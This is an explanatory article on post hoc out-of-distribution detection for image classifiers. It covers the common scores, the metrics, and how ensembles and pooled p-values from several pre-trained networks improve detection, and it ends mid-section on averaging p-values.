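# Post hoc out-of-distribution detection with ensembles of pre-trained models

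## What is post hoc out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs unlike a machine learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A neural network trained to sort images into ten classes (airplane, bird, truck and so on) computes ten numbers for each image, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability. Even for an image of an apple or a mountain, the network can only output one of its ten classes, and it often does so with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten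 digits, and the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). In this literature, an OOD input is usually one that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID for a classifier with a dog class.

A post hoc detector leaves the trained network unchanged and computes a single number, the score, from the network's logits or features (the activations in the layer just before the logits). *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the practical reasons for this approach: it requires no retraining, it does not change the network's accuracy on ID inputs, and it needs no OOD examples, which are by definition unknown before deployment.

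Write $S(x)$ for the score of input $x$, with higher values meaning "more like ID data". The detector compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) < \lambda .$$

To choose $\lambda$, the engineer scores a calibration set of held-out ID inputs and picks the value that accepts a high share of them, by convention 95%. This step uses no OOD data. Detectors differ in their choice of $S$.

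### Four scores

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. With $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

The top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even where it is misleadingly high in absolute terms.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the maximum with a sum over all classes:

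$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, here set to 1. (The energy proper is the negative of this, so low energy means ID.) Ordinary classifier training pushes this quantity up on the training data, so a low value suggests an input of another kind. The algebra also shows what MSP loses. At $T=1$ the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both of those terms tend to be larger on ID inputs, and the subtraction cancels part of the difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which are almost useless for telling them apart, and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Energy has a weakness of its own, which *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct: some classes get larger logits on ID data whatever the image, so *TriScore* subtracts the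 average ID logit of each class before taking the sum.

The other two scores work on the features, written $\phi(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and took the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

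$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c) .$$

An input is probably unfamiliar if it lies far from every class, relative to how widely the classes spread. Published figures for this score should be compared carefully because the name covers several methods. With CIFAR-10 as ID and images of house numbers as OOD, the formula alone detected 54.51% of OOD images while accepting 95% of ID images, compared with 32.47% for MSP. It detected 96.42% after Lee and colleagues slightly perturbed each input and took a weighted sum of the scores from the network's layers.

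The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on such features, which failed it, and they dropped the assumption. Their KNN score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature, with a minus sign:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \phi(x)/\lVert \phi(x)\rVert_2 .$$

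If even the $k$-th closest training image is far away, the input lies where training data was sparse. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet. They found it essential to rescale every feature vector to length one. ID feature vectors are typically longer than OOD ones, so two ID images can be far apart without rescaling.

### TPR, FPR95 and AUROC

In OOD detection metrics, "positive" means ID, even though the detector is looking for OOD inputs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts, and FPR95 is that share when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower FPR95 is better, and a score that carried no information would get 95%. AUROC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, needs no threshold. It is the probability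 that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so chance is 50%.

Suppose twenty ID inputs have the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as scores, and five OOD inputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.5 and 6.5. A threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, a TPR of 95%. It also accepts one of the five OOD inputs, the one at 6.5, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the fraction of the 100 possible ID–OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. This is true of all 60 pairs involving the three lowest OOD inputs, 19 of the 20 involving 1.5, and 14 of the 20 involving 6.5, so AUROC is 93%. If the highest OOD score were 2.5 instead of 6.5, AUROC would rise to 97% but FPR95 would stay at 20%, which is why papers report both.

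*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead treats OOD as positive and uses higher scores to indicate OOD. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison intact. But it can change FPR95. With OOD as positive, the detector in the example must detect at least 95% of OOD inputs, which means all five. To do so, it must also flag the six ID inputs with scores below 6.5, so its FPR95 is 30%.

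### The p-value

A raw score means little outside its own network. An energy score of 11 may be ordinary for one classifier and extreme for another. The p-value puts scores on a common scale: it is the probability that an ID input scores as low as the test input or lower,

$$p(x^*) = P\big(S(x) \le S(x^*) \,\big|\, x \text{ is ID}\big),$$

and the usual estimate is the share of calibration inputs scoring at or below $S(x^*)$. If the twenty ID inputs above are the calibration set, the OOD input at 6.5 has a p-value of 6/20, or 0.30, and looks perfectly normal.

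For a single network, thresholding the p-value gives the same decisions as thresholding the score. If the calibration set has 1,000 inputs with distinct scores, a threshold at the 51st lowest score accepts 950 of them. A test input scores below that threshold exactly when at most 50 calibration scores are at or below its own, which means its p-value is at most 0.05. Requiring a p-value strictly below 0.05 changes the decision only for inputs that score between the 50th and 51st lowest calibration scores, and that gap shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. Xue, He and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for large samples in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*.

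They also rely on the p-value of an ID input being uniform between 0 and 1, which is true if the score is continuous. For example, 5% of ID inputs fall in the lowest 5% of ID scores, and 20% in the lowest 20%. This holds for any continuous score on any network, so p-values can be compared across networks. A p-value of 0.03 or lower is equally rare among ID inputs on every network.

### The standard test beds

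Two collections of datasets have carried most of the comparisons. In the smaller one the ID data is CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 pixels square. The OOD images come from SVHN (house numbers), LSUN, iSUN and Places365 (mostly scenes), and Textures. In the larger one the ID data is ImageNet-1K, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the OOD images come from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures, restricted to categories that ImageNet-1K lacks. Sun and colleagues ran all four scores on both, using one ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and one ResNet-50 for ImageNet (convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers). These are their averages over the OOD sets, in percent:

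| Score | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.67 | 90.86 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
| Energy | 38.02 | 93.05 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.94 | 86.50 | 87.43 | 55.47 |
| KNN | 29.15 | 94.55 | 54.68 | 84.37 |

The figures date from 2022 and are mainly of historical interest, but they show how unstable a ranking can be. On ImageNet, KNN has the better FPR95 and energy the better AUROC. The averages also hide large differences between test sets. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 9.24% of the house numbers but 83.50% of the Places365 scenes. On three of the four ImageNet test sets, its FPR95 was above 95%, which is worse than accepting 95% of all inputs at random.

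Changing the network could matter more than changing the score. Sun and colleagues kept KNN but used networks trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Average FPR95 fell to 11.07% on CIFAR-10 and 38.47% on ImageNet. This gives some reason to use a model zoo instead of a single network. A model zoo is a collection of pre-trained networks that differ in architecture, training data or training objective. For CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues assembled five ResNets of different depths, a DenseNet (another convolutional design) and a contrastively trained ResNet-18. Their method, ZODE, combines the networks' p-values.

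### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers call inputs far-OOD when they look nothing like the ID classes, such as house numbers shown to a network that knows airplanes and birds. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID classes, such as an unfamiliar species of bird shown to a network that knows other birds. Zhang and colleagues observe that most OOD sets in the literature are far-OOD. They built OpenOOD, a shared code library and leaderboard, to make comparisons fairer, and version 1.5 covers about 40 methods. It reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, and it tunes detectors on OOD images whose categories do not appear in the test. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers picked by hand. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The suite is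 still a common reference. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses its datasets and splits.

Which score performs best can depend on whether the data is near-OOD or far-OOD. On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark with a ResNet-50, KNN had a higher AUROC than MSP on far-OOD data (90.18% against 85.23%) but a lower one on near-OOD data (71.10% against 76.02%).

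The ImageNet split is somewhat circular, however. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say what counts as semantically close to them, so they sorted the datasets by how badly detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by definition. For the CIFAR benchmarks they grouped datasets by content, and the gap is less regular. With CIFAR-100 as ID, MSP reached a higher AUROC on near-OOD (80.27%) than on far-OOD (77.76%).

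### Where single-model detectors stand

Papers from 2025 and 2026 agree that post hoc methods are weakest on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the ID classes. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, say that post hoc scores plateau on these inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, paired post hoc OOD scores with MSP, which they used to catch the classifier's own mistakes, and found that the extra score helped clearly on far-OOD but only marginally on near-OOD. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) calls post hoc methods "highly effective" on far-OOD and reports degraded performance on near-OOD. The gap can be large even for a single detector: *TINS* (2026), which builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, reports an FPR95 of 0.21% on iNaturalist (far-OOD) and 61.68% on SSB-hard (near-OOD).

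Larger networks have not closed this gap. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to show none of its 1,000 classes, and ran 21 post hoc detectors on eight classifiers. The best pairing, a seven-billion-parameter network with a refined Mahalanobis score, still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images at 95% TPR. Refined Mahalanobis scores, fitted on features rescaled to length one, did best on six of the eight classifiers, unlike the plain version in 2022.

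There is also no dependable rule for choosing the network. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. No detector was best throughout. Up to the 76.19% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, more accurate networks tended to detect OOD inputs better (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.082, so among the more accurate networks, which an engineer would normally prefer, accuracy is almost no help in predicting which will detect OOD inputs better.

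## Why can several models detect what one misses?

Two networks with the same architecture and training data, and almost the same accuracy, can differ greatly as OOD detectors. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao et al., 2023) trained a DenseNet-121 five times on ImageNet-1K, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. The five networks' accuracies ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but their FPR95 on iNaturalist ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% with RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of an image's feature matrix before computing the energy score.

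The seed can even reverse the ranking of two scores, so a comparison on a single network could favor either one. On the network where RankFeat did worst, the plain energy score had an FPR95 of 53.31%, far better than RankFeat. On the network where RankFeat did best, energy had an FPR95 of 60.92%, clearly worse than RankFeat.

Some scores vary more than others. MSP varied by only about five points on iNaturalist across the same five networks, whereas a multi-layer Mahalanobis score on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 had an FPR95 on iSUN of 4.53% for one seed and 85.47% for another. Fang and colleagues attribute the variation to training, which gives every network a low loss on ID data but doesn't determine how it responds to other inputs. When they plotted the loss on OOD images for weights around the trained ones, the plots differed sharply from seed to seed.

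### Combining networks from different seeds

They then combined networks by averaging their logits and computing a single score from the average. For RankFeat, they first removed the strongest component within each network. The table compares the FPR95 (in percent) of four combined networks, averaged over three random choices of the four, with the average and best FPR95 of the five single networks.

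| OOD set | Energy, average seed | Energy, best seed | Energy, four combined | RankFeat, average seed | RankFeat, best seed | RankFeat, four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.30 | 52.86 | 49.23 | 63.06 | 46.58 | 40.92 |
| SUN | 56.13 | 53.31 | 52.33 | 54.87 | 34.70 | 38.68 |
| Places | 62.17 | 59.77 | 58.34 | 65.86 | 50.70 | 54.84 |
| Textures | 51.36 | 49.93 | 42.74 | 37.87 | 22.48 | 16.44 |

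The combination beat the average seed in every row. With energy it also beat the best seed on all four test sets, by one to seven points. With RankFeat it beat the best seed on iNaturalist and Textures but not on SUN or Places.

Comparing the combinations with the best seed on each test set is a demanding test, because the best seed is not always the same network. With RankFeat, one seed was best on iNaturalist and Textures and another on SUN and Places. Averaged over the four test sets, the best single network had an FPR95 of 43.1%, against 37.7% for the combinations. Finding the best seed also requires OOD data, which a post hoc detector is supposed to work without. Combining networks at least guards against deploying the one that accepts 84.70% of the iNaturalist images as in-distribution.

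Four networks have four times the parameters of one, so part of the gain might come from size alone. To check this, Fang and colleagues compared three DenseNet-121s with one ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters as the three together. With the energy score, the three smaller networks did better on all four ImageNet test sets (on iNaturalist, for example, their FPR95 was 49.65% against 57.14%). On CIFAR-10, the single larger network did better. A wide ResNet had an average FPR95 of 30.9% over five test sets, against 41.2% for three ResNet-18s of similar total size. One large network is therefore also worth trying when there is enough compute to run several small ones.

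The networks have to come from separate training runs to give the full benefit. Combining near-copies of one trained network, made by small random changes to its weights, improved detection less than combining independently trained networks did.

### Differences between training recipes

A change of seed is about the smallest difference two networks can have, whereas the 56 ResNet-50s studied by Krumpl and colleagues differ in their whole training recipe. The researchers measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from the network, the detector, the kind of OOD data and their interactions. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34.22%, followed by the interaction between network and detector at 21.05%. This interaction accounted for far more than either the network or the detector alone, so how well the two suit each other matters more than the choice of either one. When the researchers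 left out near-OOD data, on which all detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%.

A detector can be mismatched to the way a model was trained. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large activations before computing a score, so it relies on the activation patterns of a conventionally trained network. Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Detectors that use distances or feature statistics are less affected. GRAM, which computes statistics of the features at many layers, performed only 1.74% worse on average with other training recipes than on the conventionally trained ResNet-50.

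These figures for whole test sets show that networks differ in how well they detect OOD images, but combining them only helps if they also fail on different images. One result from the same study bears on individual images, though it compares detection scores, not networks. MSP separated OOD images well from ID images that the classifier got right (an AUROC of 90.72%) but poorly from those it got wrong (67.70%), while GRAM scored 89.67% and 89.66%. Two detectors of similar overall quality can therefore make mistakes on different images.

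### Disagreement as a sign of OOD inputs

Researchers have explained the success of ensembles in two ways. The older explanation is that an OOD input makes the members disagree. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, still present it as the intuitive principle that members agree near the training data and diverge far from it. The reasoning is that training made all members fit the same images but did not constrain them to agree elsewhere.

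The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. Let $p_i(x)$ be the class probabilities from member $i$ of $m$, and let $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ be their entropy, which is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. Then

$$\text{MI}(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m p_i(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m H\big(p_i(x)\big).$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the members. Suppose there are two classes and two members. If both members give each class 50% on one input, the two terms are equal and mutual information is zero. If, on a second input, one member gives 99% to the first class and the other gives 99% to the second, the averaged prediction is still 50% for each class, but each member is confident, so mutual information is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. According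 to the older explanation, the second input is the suspicious one.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five ResNet-50s that differed only in their seeds. The ID data was ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. The nine OOD sets ranged from closely related ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. These are the mean values of FPR95 over the nine sets, in percent:

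| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.55 | 63.53 (from averaged probabilities) |
| Entropy | 62.12 | 57.48 (averaged entropies) |
| Energy | 47.71 | 43.38 (averaged energies) |
| Mutual information | – | 78.84 |

Disagreement among five networks detected out-of-distribution inputs less well than the entropy of one network. On iNaturalist the gap was about 30 points (90.05% against 59.22%). The ensemble was still useful, because each of the three ordinary scores improved when computed from all five networks.

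Mutual information, which measures disagreement between ensemble members, failed because single networks already give uncertain predictions for many OOD images. When every member spreads its probability over many classes, the members can't disagree much, so mutual information is low for the same images that high entropy identifies as OOD. Xia and Bouganis also compared ID and OOD images with the same average entropy. The two groups had similar mutual information, apart from a small difference on Textures, so disagreement added little even as a supplement to entropy. The exception was ImageNet-O, which was built from images that a ResNet classifies confidently. Confident members can still disagree, which probably explains why mutual information was the best score there.

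*Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) reports a similar result for five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a set in which one image in five showed a house number. Predictions for the house numbers tended to have high entropy, but the networks did not disagree systematically more on them than on the ID images. The paper cites three other studies in which disagreement was also the weaker signal. It notes that disagreement among $m$ members can add at most $\log m$ to the entropy, which is 1.61 for five members, however strange the input is. Disagreement does not help if all members are confident and wrong in the same way.

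Some papers report better results for mutual information. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found it the best of several scores for OOD detection, whether the ID data was CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found it best on CIFAR-10, but noted that this may depend on the kind of shift and on the evaluation. Both papers compared it with other measures of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge, so it could still do worse than an averaged entropy or energy. Other measures of disagreement may also work better. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) describes mutual information as promising but not optimal and proposes measuring how much the largest logit varies across sampled versions of a network.

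### Members that make different errors

Xia and Bouganis explain this more simply by treating OOD detection as binary classification, with each ensemble member classifying images as ID or OOD. If the members make mistakes on different images, averaging lets them correct each other, as it does in ordinary classification.

Suppose a detector accepts images that score above 0 as ID, and there are two OOD images. Network A scores them 1 and −3, and network B scores them −3 and 1, so each network wrongly accepts one image. The average is −1 for both images, so the combined detector flags both. Averaging can also help with ID images. If an ID image scores 3 on network A and −1 on network B, B alone would reject it, but the average is 1 and the combined detector accepts it. The two networks' scores differ by 4 for all three images, so the size of the disagreement could not be used to distinguish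 the ID image from the OOD images.

If this explanation is right, the choice of score still matters, because averaging removes only part of the error. Energy was the best of the three scores with one network and with five.

The formal argument uses Jensen's inequality. Suppose that a linear rescaling, the same for all members, turns each score into a probability, and let $q_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the correct answer, ID or OOD. The member's log loss is $-\log q_i$. Since this function is convex,

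$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m q_i\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \big(-\log q_i\big).$$

The averaged detector's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, but it can easily be higher than the loss of the best member. For example, if two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, with a loss of 0.36. That is lower than the members' average loss of 0.40 but much higher than the first member's loss of 0.11. The inequality applies to log loss and does not guarantee any improvement in FPR95 or AUROC.

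Fang and colleagues report an ensemble that did much better than the average of its members but worse than the best one. Using energy scores on CIFAR-10, they averaged the logits of a ResNet-18 and a much better wide ResNet. On house numbers, the FPR95 (lower is better) was 62.67% for the ResNet-18, 21.94% for the wide ResNet and 27.49% for the pair.

Their own proof has the same limit. It shows that, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, the combined classifier has a smaller gap between its ID accuracy and its accuracy on shifted data than its members have on average. (Accuracy on shifted data is also different from OOD detection.) The proof assumes that the classifiers' weight vectors have similar lengths and point in nearly the same direction. Averaging such similar classifiers gains almost nothing, so the proof covers the case in which combining helps least.

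### How correlation limits the gain

A simple model gives a rough idea of how different the errors have to be. Suppose that $m$ networks each produce a score with variance 1 within both the ID and OOD groups, and that the means of the two groups are $d$ apart. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of any two networks within each group. When $\rho$ is high, an OOD image with an unusually high score on one network tends to have an unusually high score on the others too.

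Averaging the $m$ scores leaves the means $d$ apart. It changes the variance to

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big(m + m(m-1)\rho\big) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m},$$

because each of the $m$ scores contributes its variance of 1 and each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs contributes a covariance of $\rho$. In standard deviations of the average, the separation is therefore

$$D = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}} .$$

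If the scores are normally distributed, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean. FPR95 is then $\Phi(1.645 - D)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Take $d = 2$. A single network has an FPR95 of about 36%. Seven networks with uncorrelated scores have a separation of 5.29, and FPR95 falls to about 0.01%. If $\rho = 0.6$, however, the separation only reaches 2.47 and FPR95 is still about 21%. More networks barely help, since $D$ cannot exceed $2/\sqrt{0.6} = 2.58$, which puts a floor under FPR95 near 17%. The table gives FPR95 for other cases with $d = 2$:

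| Correlation | 1 network | 2 networks | 7 networks | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 12% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 34% | 33% | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second network alone brings nearly half of all the improvement that is possible.

Networks that differ only in their seeds appear to be more correlated than that. Fang and colleagues' energy results, averaged over the four ImageNet test sets, were 56.2% for one DenseNet-121, 52.7% for two, 51.4% for three and 50.7% for four. With $d = 1.49$ and $\rho = 0.78$, the formula reproduces all four figures to within a tenth of a point. The fit is only indicative, because it has two free parameters and the experiment averaged logits, not scores. If the fit holds, the floor is about 48%, so adding more seeds would help little.

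Xia and Bouganis's results with five ResNet-50s suggest much the same correlation, and they also show why ensembles help less on near-OOD data. Averaging the energy score over the five networks lowered FPR95 from 46.18% to 40.14% on iNaturalist, but only from 82.57% to 80.47% on the closely related ImageNet classes. By the formula for FPR95, the separation grew by a factor of about 1.1 in both cases, which for five networks implies a correlation of roughly 0.8. Averaging multiplies the separation that single networks achieve, so when that separation is small, as on near-OOD data, a 10% increase lowers FPR95 only slightly.

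The same model shows when a weak member does harm. Let two networks have separations $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1$ the larger. Their average separates better than the stronger network alone only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+\rho)} - 1 .$$

For the combination to beat the stronger network alone, the weaker network needs 41% of the stronger one's separation if their scores are uncorrelated, and 79% if $\rho = 0.6$. The ratio was about 55% for the ResNet-18 and the wide ResNet on house numbers, so the loss from combining them is expected unless their scores were almost uncorrelated. Similar networks are safe to combine, but their scores are highly correlated, while a very different network may be too weak to help.

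### Training the members to differ

If correlation between the members is the obstacle, training them to be different should help. This tests the explanation, though it is no longer post hoc detection because it requires new networks. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, trained five networks together and penalized them for relying on the same parts of an image. For each network they computed a saliency map, which marks the regions that most influence the prediction. They then added the average cosine similarity between the networks' maps to the usual training loss. The method is called saliency-diversified deep ensembles (SDDE).

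On OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark, SDDE raised far-OOD AUROC to 85.98%, from 82.72% for an ordinary ensemble. Nearly all of that gain came from scoring inputs by the largest averaged logit instead of the largest averaged probability, which the ordinary ensemble used. When Dereka and colleagues gave both ensembles the logit score, the ordinary one reached 85.80%, so the diversity penalty added only 0.18 points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the remaining gains were between 0.2 and 0.4 points. SDDE kept a clear advantage on near-OOD data only for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 96.24% against 93.45%.

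The penalty may have done so little because it hardly changed the correlation between the members' predictions, which went from 0.589 to 0.593 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.937 to 0.938 on ImageNet. These figures are for classification, so they are only a rough guide to the correlation between OOD scores. ADP, an earlier method that pushes apart the probabilities that members assign to the wrong classes, cut the correlation on ImageNet to 0.81. But lowering $\rho$ helps little if $d$ also falls, and ADP raised the networks' average classification error from 25.41% to 34.56%. With the logit score, the ADP ensemble did slightly better than the ordinary one on near-OOD data (75.82% against 75.21%) and worse on far-OOD data (84.03% against 85.80%).

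## How are scores or p-values from several models averaged?

An engineer can average the features, logits, class probabilities or final scores of several networks. In the experiments with different seeds, Fang and colleagues averaged logits, whereas Xia and Bouganis averaged final energy scores. The earlier the averaging happens, the more the networks must have in common:

| What is averaged | What the networks must share |
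|---|---|
| Features | The number of features, and the meaning of each one |
| Logits | The same classes in the same order, and a similar scale |
| Class probabilities | The same classes in the same order |
| Final scores | Only the ID data, once the scores are on a common scale |

Separately trained networks rarely have matching features, even if their architecture is identical, because nothing in training ties a given visual pattern to a given position in the feature vector. Logits and probabilities match if all networks learned the same classes. A model zoo may not meet this condition, for example if it includes a contrastively trained network that has features but no logits. Final scores can be combined in any zoo because each network gives one number per image.

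Averaging logits and averaging scores can give different results. Suppose two networks with two classes assign an image the logits (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each network has an energy score of about 10, so the average score is about 10. The averaged logits are (5, 5), which have an energy score of 5.69. If both networks had produced (10, 0), both methods would have given about 10. Averaging logits therefore lowers the energy score when networks disagree about the class, while averaging energy scores is unaffected by the disagreement.

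### Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose network A's energy scores on ID images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and network B's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An OOD image scores 6 on A, which is extremely low, and 52 on B, which is ordinary. An ID image scores 10.5 on A and 38 on B, both within the normal range.

| | A | B | Raw average | Average after standardizing | Mean p-value |
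|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD image | 6 | 52 | 29 | −1.90 | 0.29 |
| ID image | 10.5 | 38 | 24.25 | −0.35 | 0.40 |

The raw average ranks the OOD image as the more normal of the two because B's scores have a larger spread. If the two models' scores are independent, B accounts for 99% of the variance of the average, so its score outweighs A's evidence that the image is OOD. The models' different means don't affect the ranking, since they shift every image's average equally.

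Standardizing repairs this. For each network, the engineer computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the scores on the calibration set and replaces each score $S_i(x)$ with

$$Z_i(x) = \frac{S_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The OOD image now has −4 on A and 0.2 on B, and its average is clearly lower. But standardized scores can still have distributions of different shapes, because standardizing does not remove skewness or multiple peaks, as Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combine and Conquer*. They recommend p-values, which have the same uniform distribution on ID data for every network.

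Converting a network's scores to p-values preserves their order, but a plain mean of p-values makes little use of how extreme the lowest scores are. In the example, if the scores are normal and independent, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is −1.16 for the standardized average and 0.158 for the mean p-value. The standardized average flags the OOD image, but the mean p-value accepts it because 0.29 is above the threshold. B's p-value of 0.58 keeps the mean that high even though A's is about 0.00003, and the mean would be nearly the same if A's were 0.01.

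### Four pooling rules

Other ways of pooling give extreme p-values more weight. For $m$ networks with p-values $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the main rules are

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m p_i, \qquad F = -2\sum_{i=1}^m \ln p_i, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Phi^{-1}(p_i), \qquad p_{\min} = \min_i p_i .$$

Fisher's method uses $F$, the sum of logarithms. Stouffer's method uses $Z$, in which $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each p-value into a normal score (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.025 becomes −1.96). A low $\bar p$, $Z$ or $p_{\min}$ suggests an OOD input, as does a high $F$.

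If the p-values of an ID input are independent, each pooled number has a known distribution. $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, $Z$ is standard normal, and $p_{\min}$ falls below $t$ with probability $1-(1-t)^m$. Each rule therefore gives a single combined p-value. The table gives these values for two inputs, each seen by seven networks. On the first input, one network has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other six have 0.5. On the second, all seven have 0.2.

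| Rule | One at 0.0001, six at 0.5 | All seven at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Stouffer | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Fisher | 0.021 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.0007 | 0.79 |

At the 5% level, the mean and Stouffer's method flag only the input with a fairly low p-value from every network. Fisher's method and the minimum flag only the input with a very low p-value from one network. Fisher's method is a compromise, since its combined p-value for the other input is just above 0.05.

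The rules also differ in how they treat a network that is confidently wrong. If two networks give an OOD input p-values of 0.001 and 0.999, Stouffer's method converts these to normal scores of −3.09 and 3.09, which cancel and give a combined p-value of 0.5. Fisher's method sums the logarithms of the p-values. The logarithm of 0.999 is almost zero, so it barely changes the sum, and the combined p-value stays low, at 0.008.

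Fisher's and Stouffer's methods fail if a p-value is exactly zero, which happens whenever an input scores below the entire calibration set. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by adding one to both the number of calibration scores at or below the input's score and the size of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is then 1/1001, so one network can add at most 13.8 to $F$.

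### Why 0.05 is the wrong threshold for a mean p-value

An average of several p-values is not uniform on ID data, even though each p-value is. High and low values partly cancel, so the mean gathers around 0.5 and seldom gets close to zero. For independent p-values the sum follows the Irwin–Hall distribution,

$$P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m p_i \le s\Big) = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor s\rfloor} (-1)^k \binom{m}{k}(s-k)^m .$$

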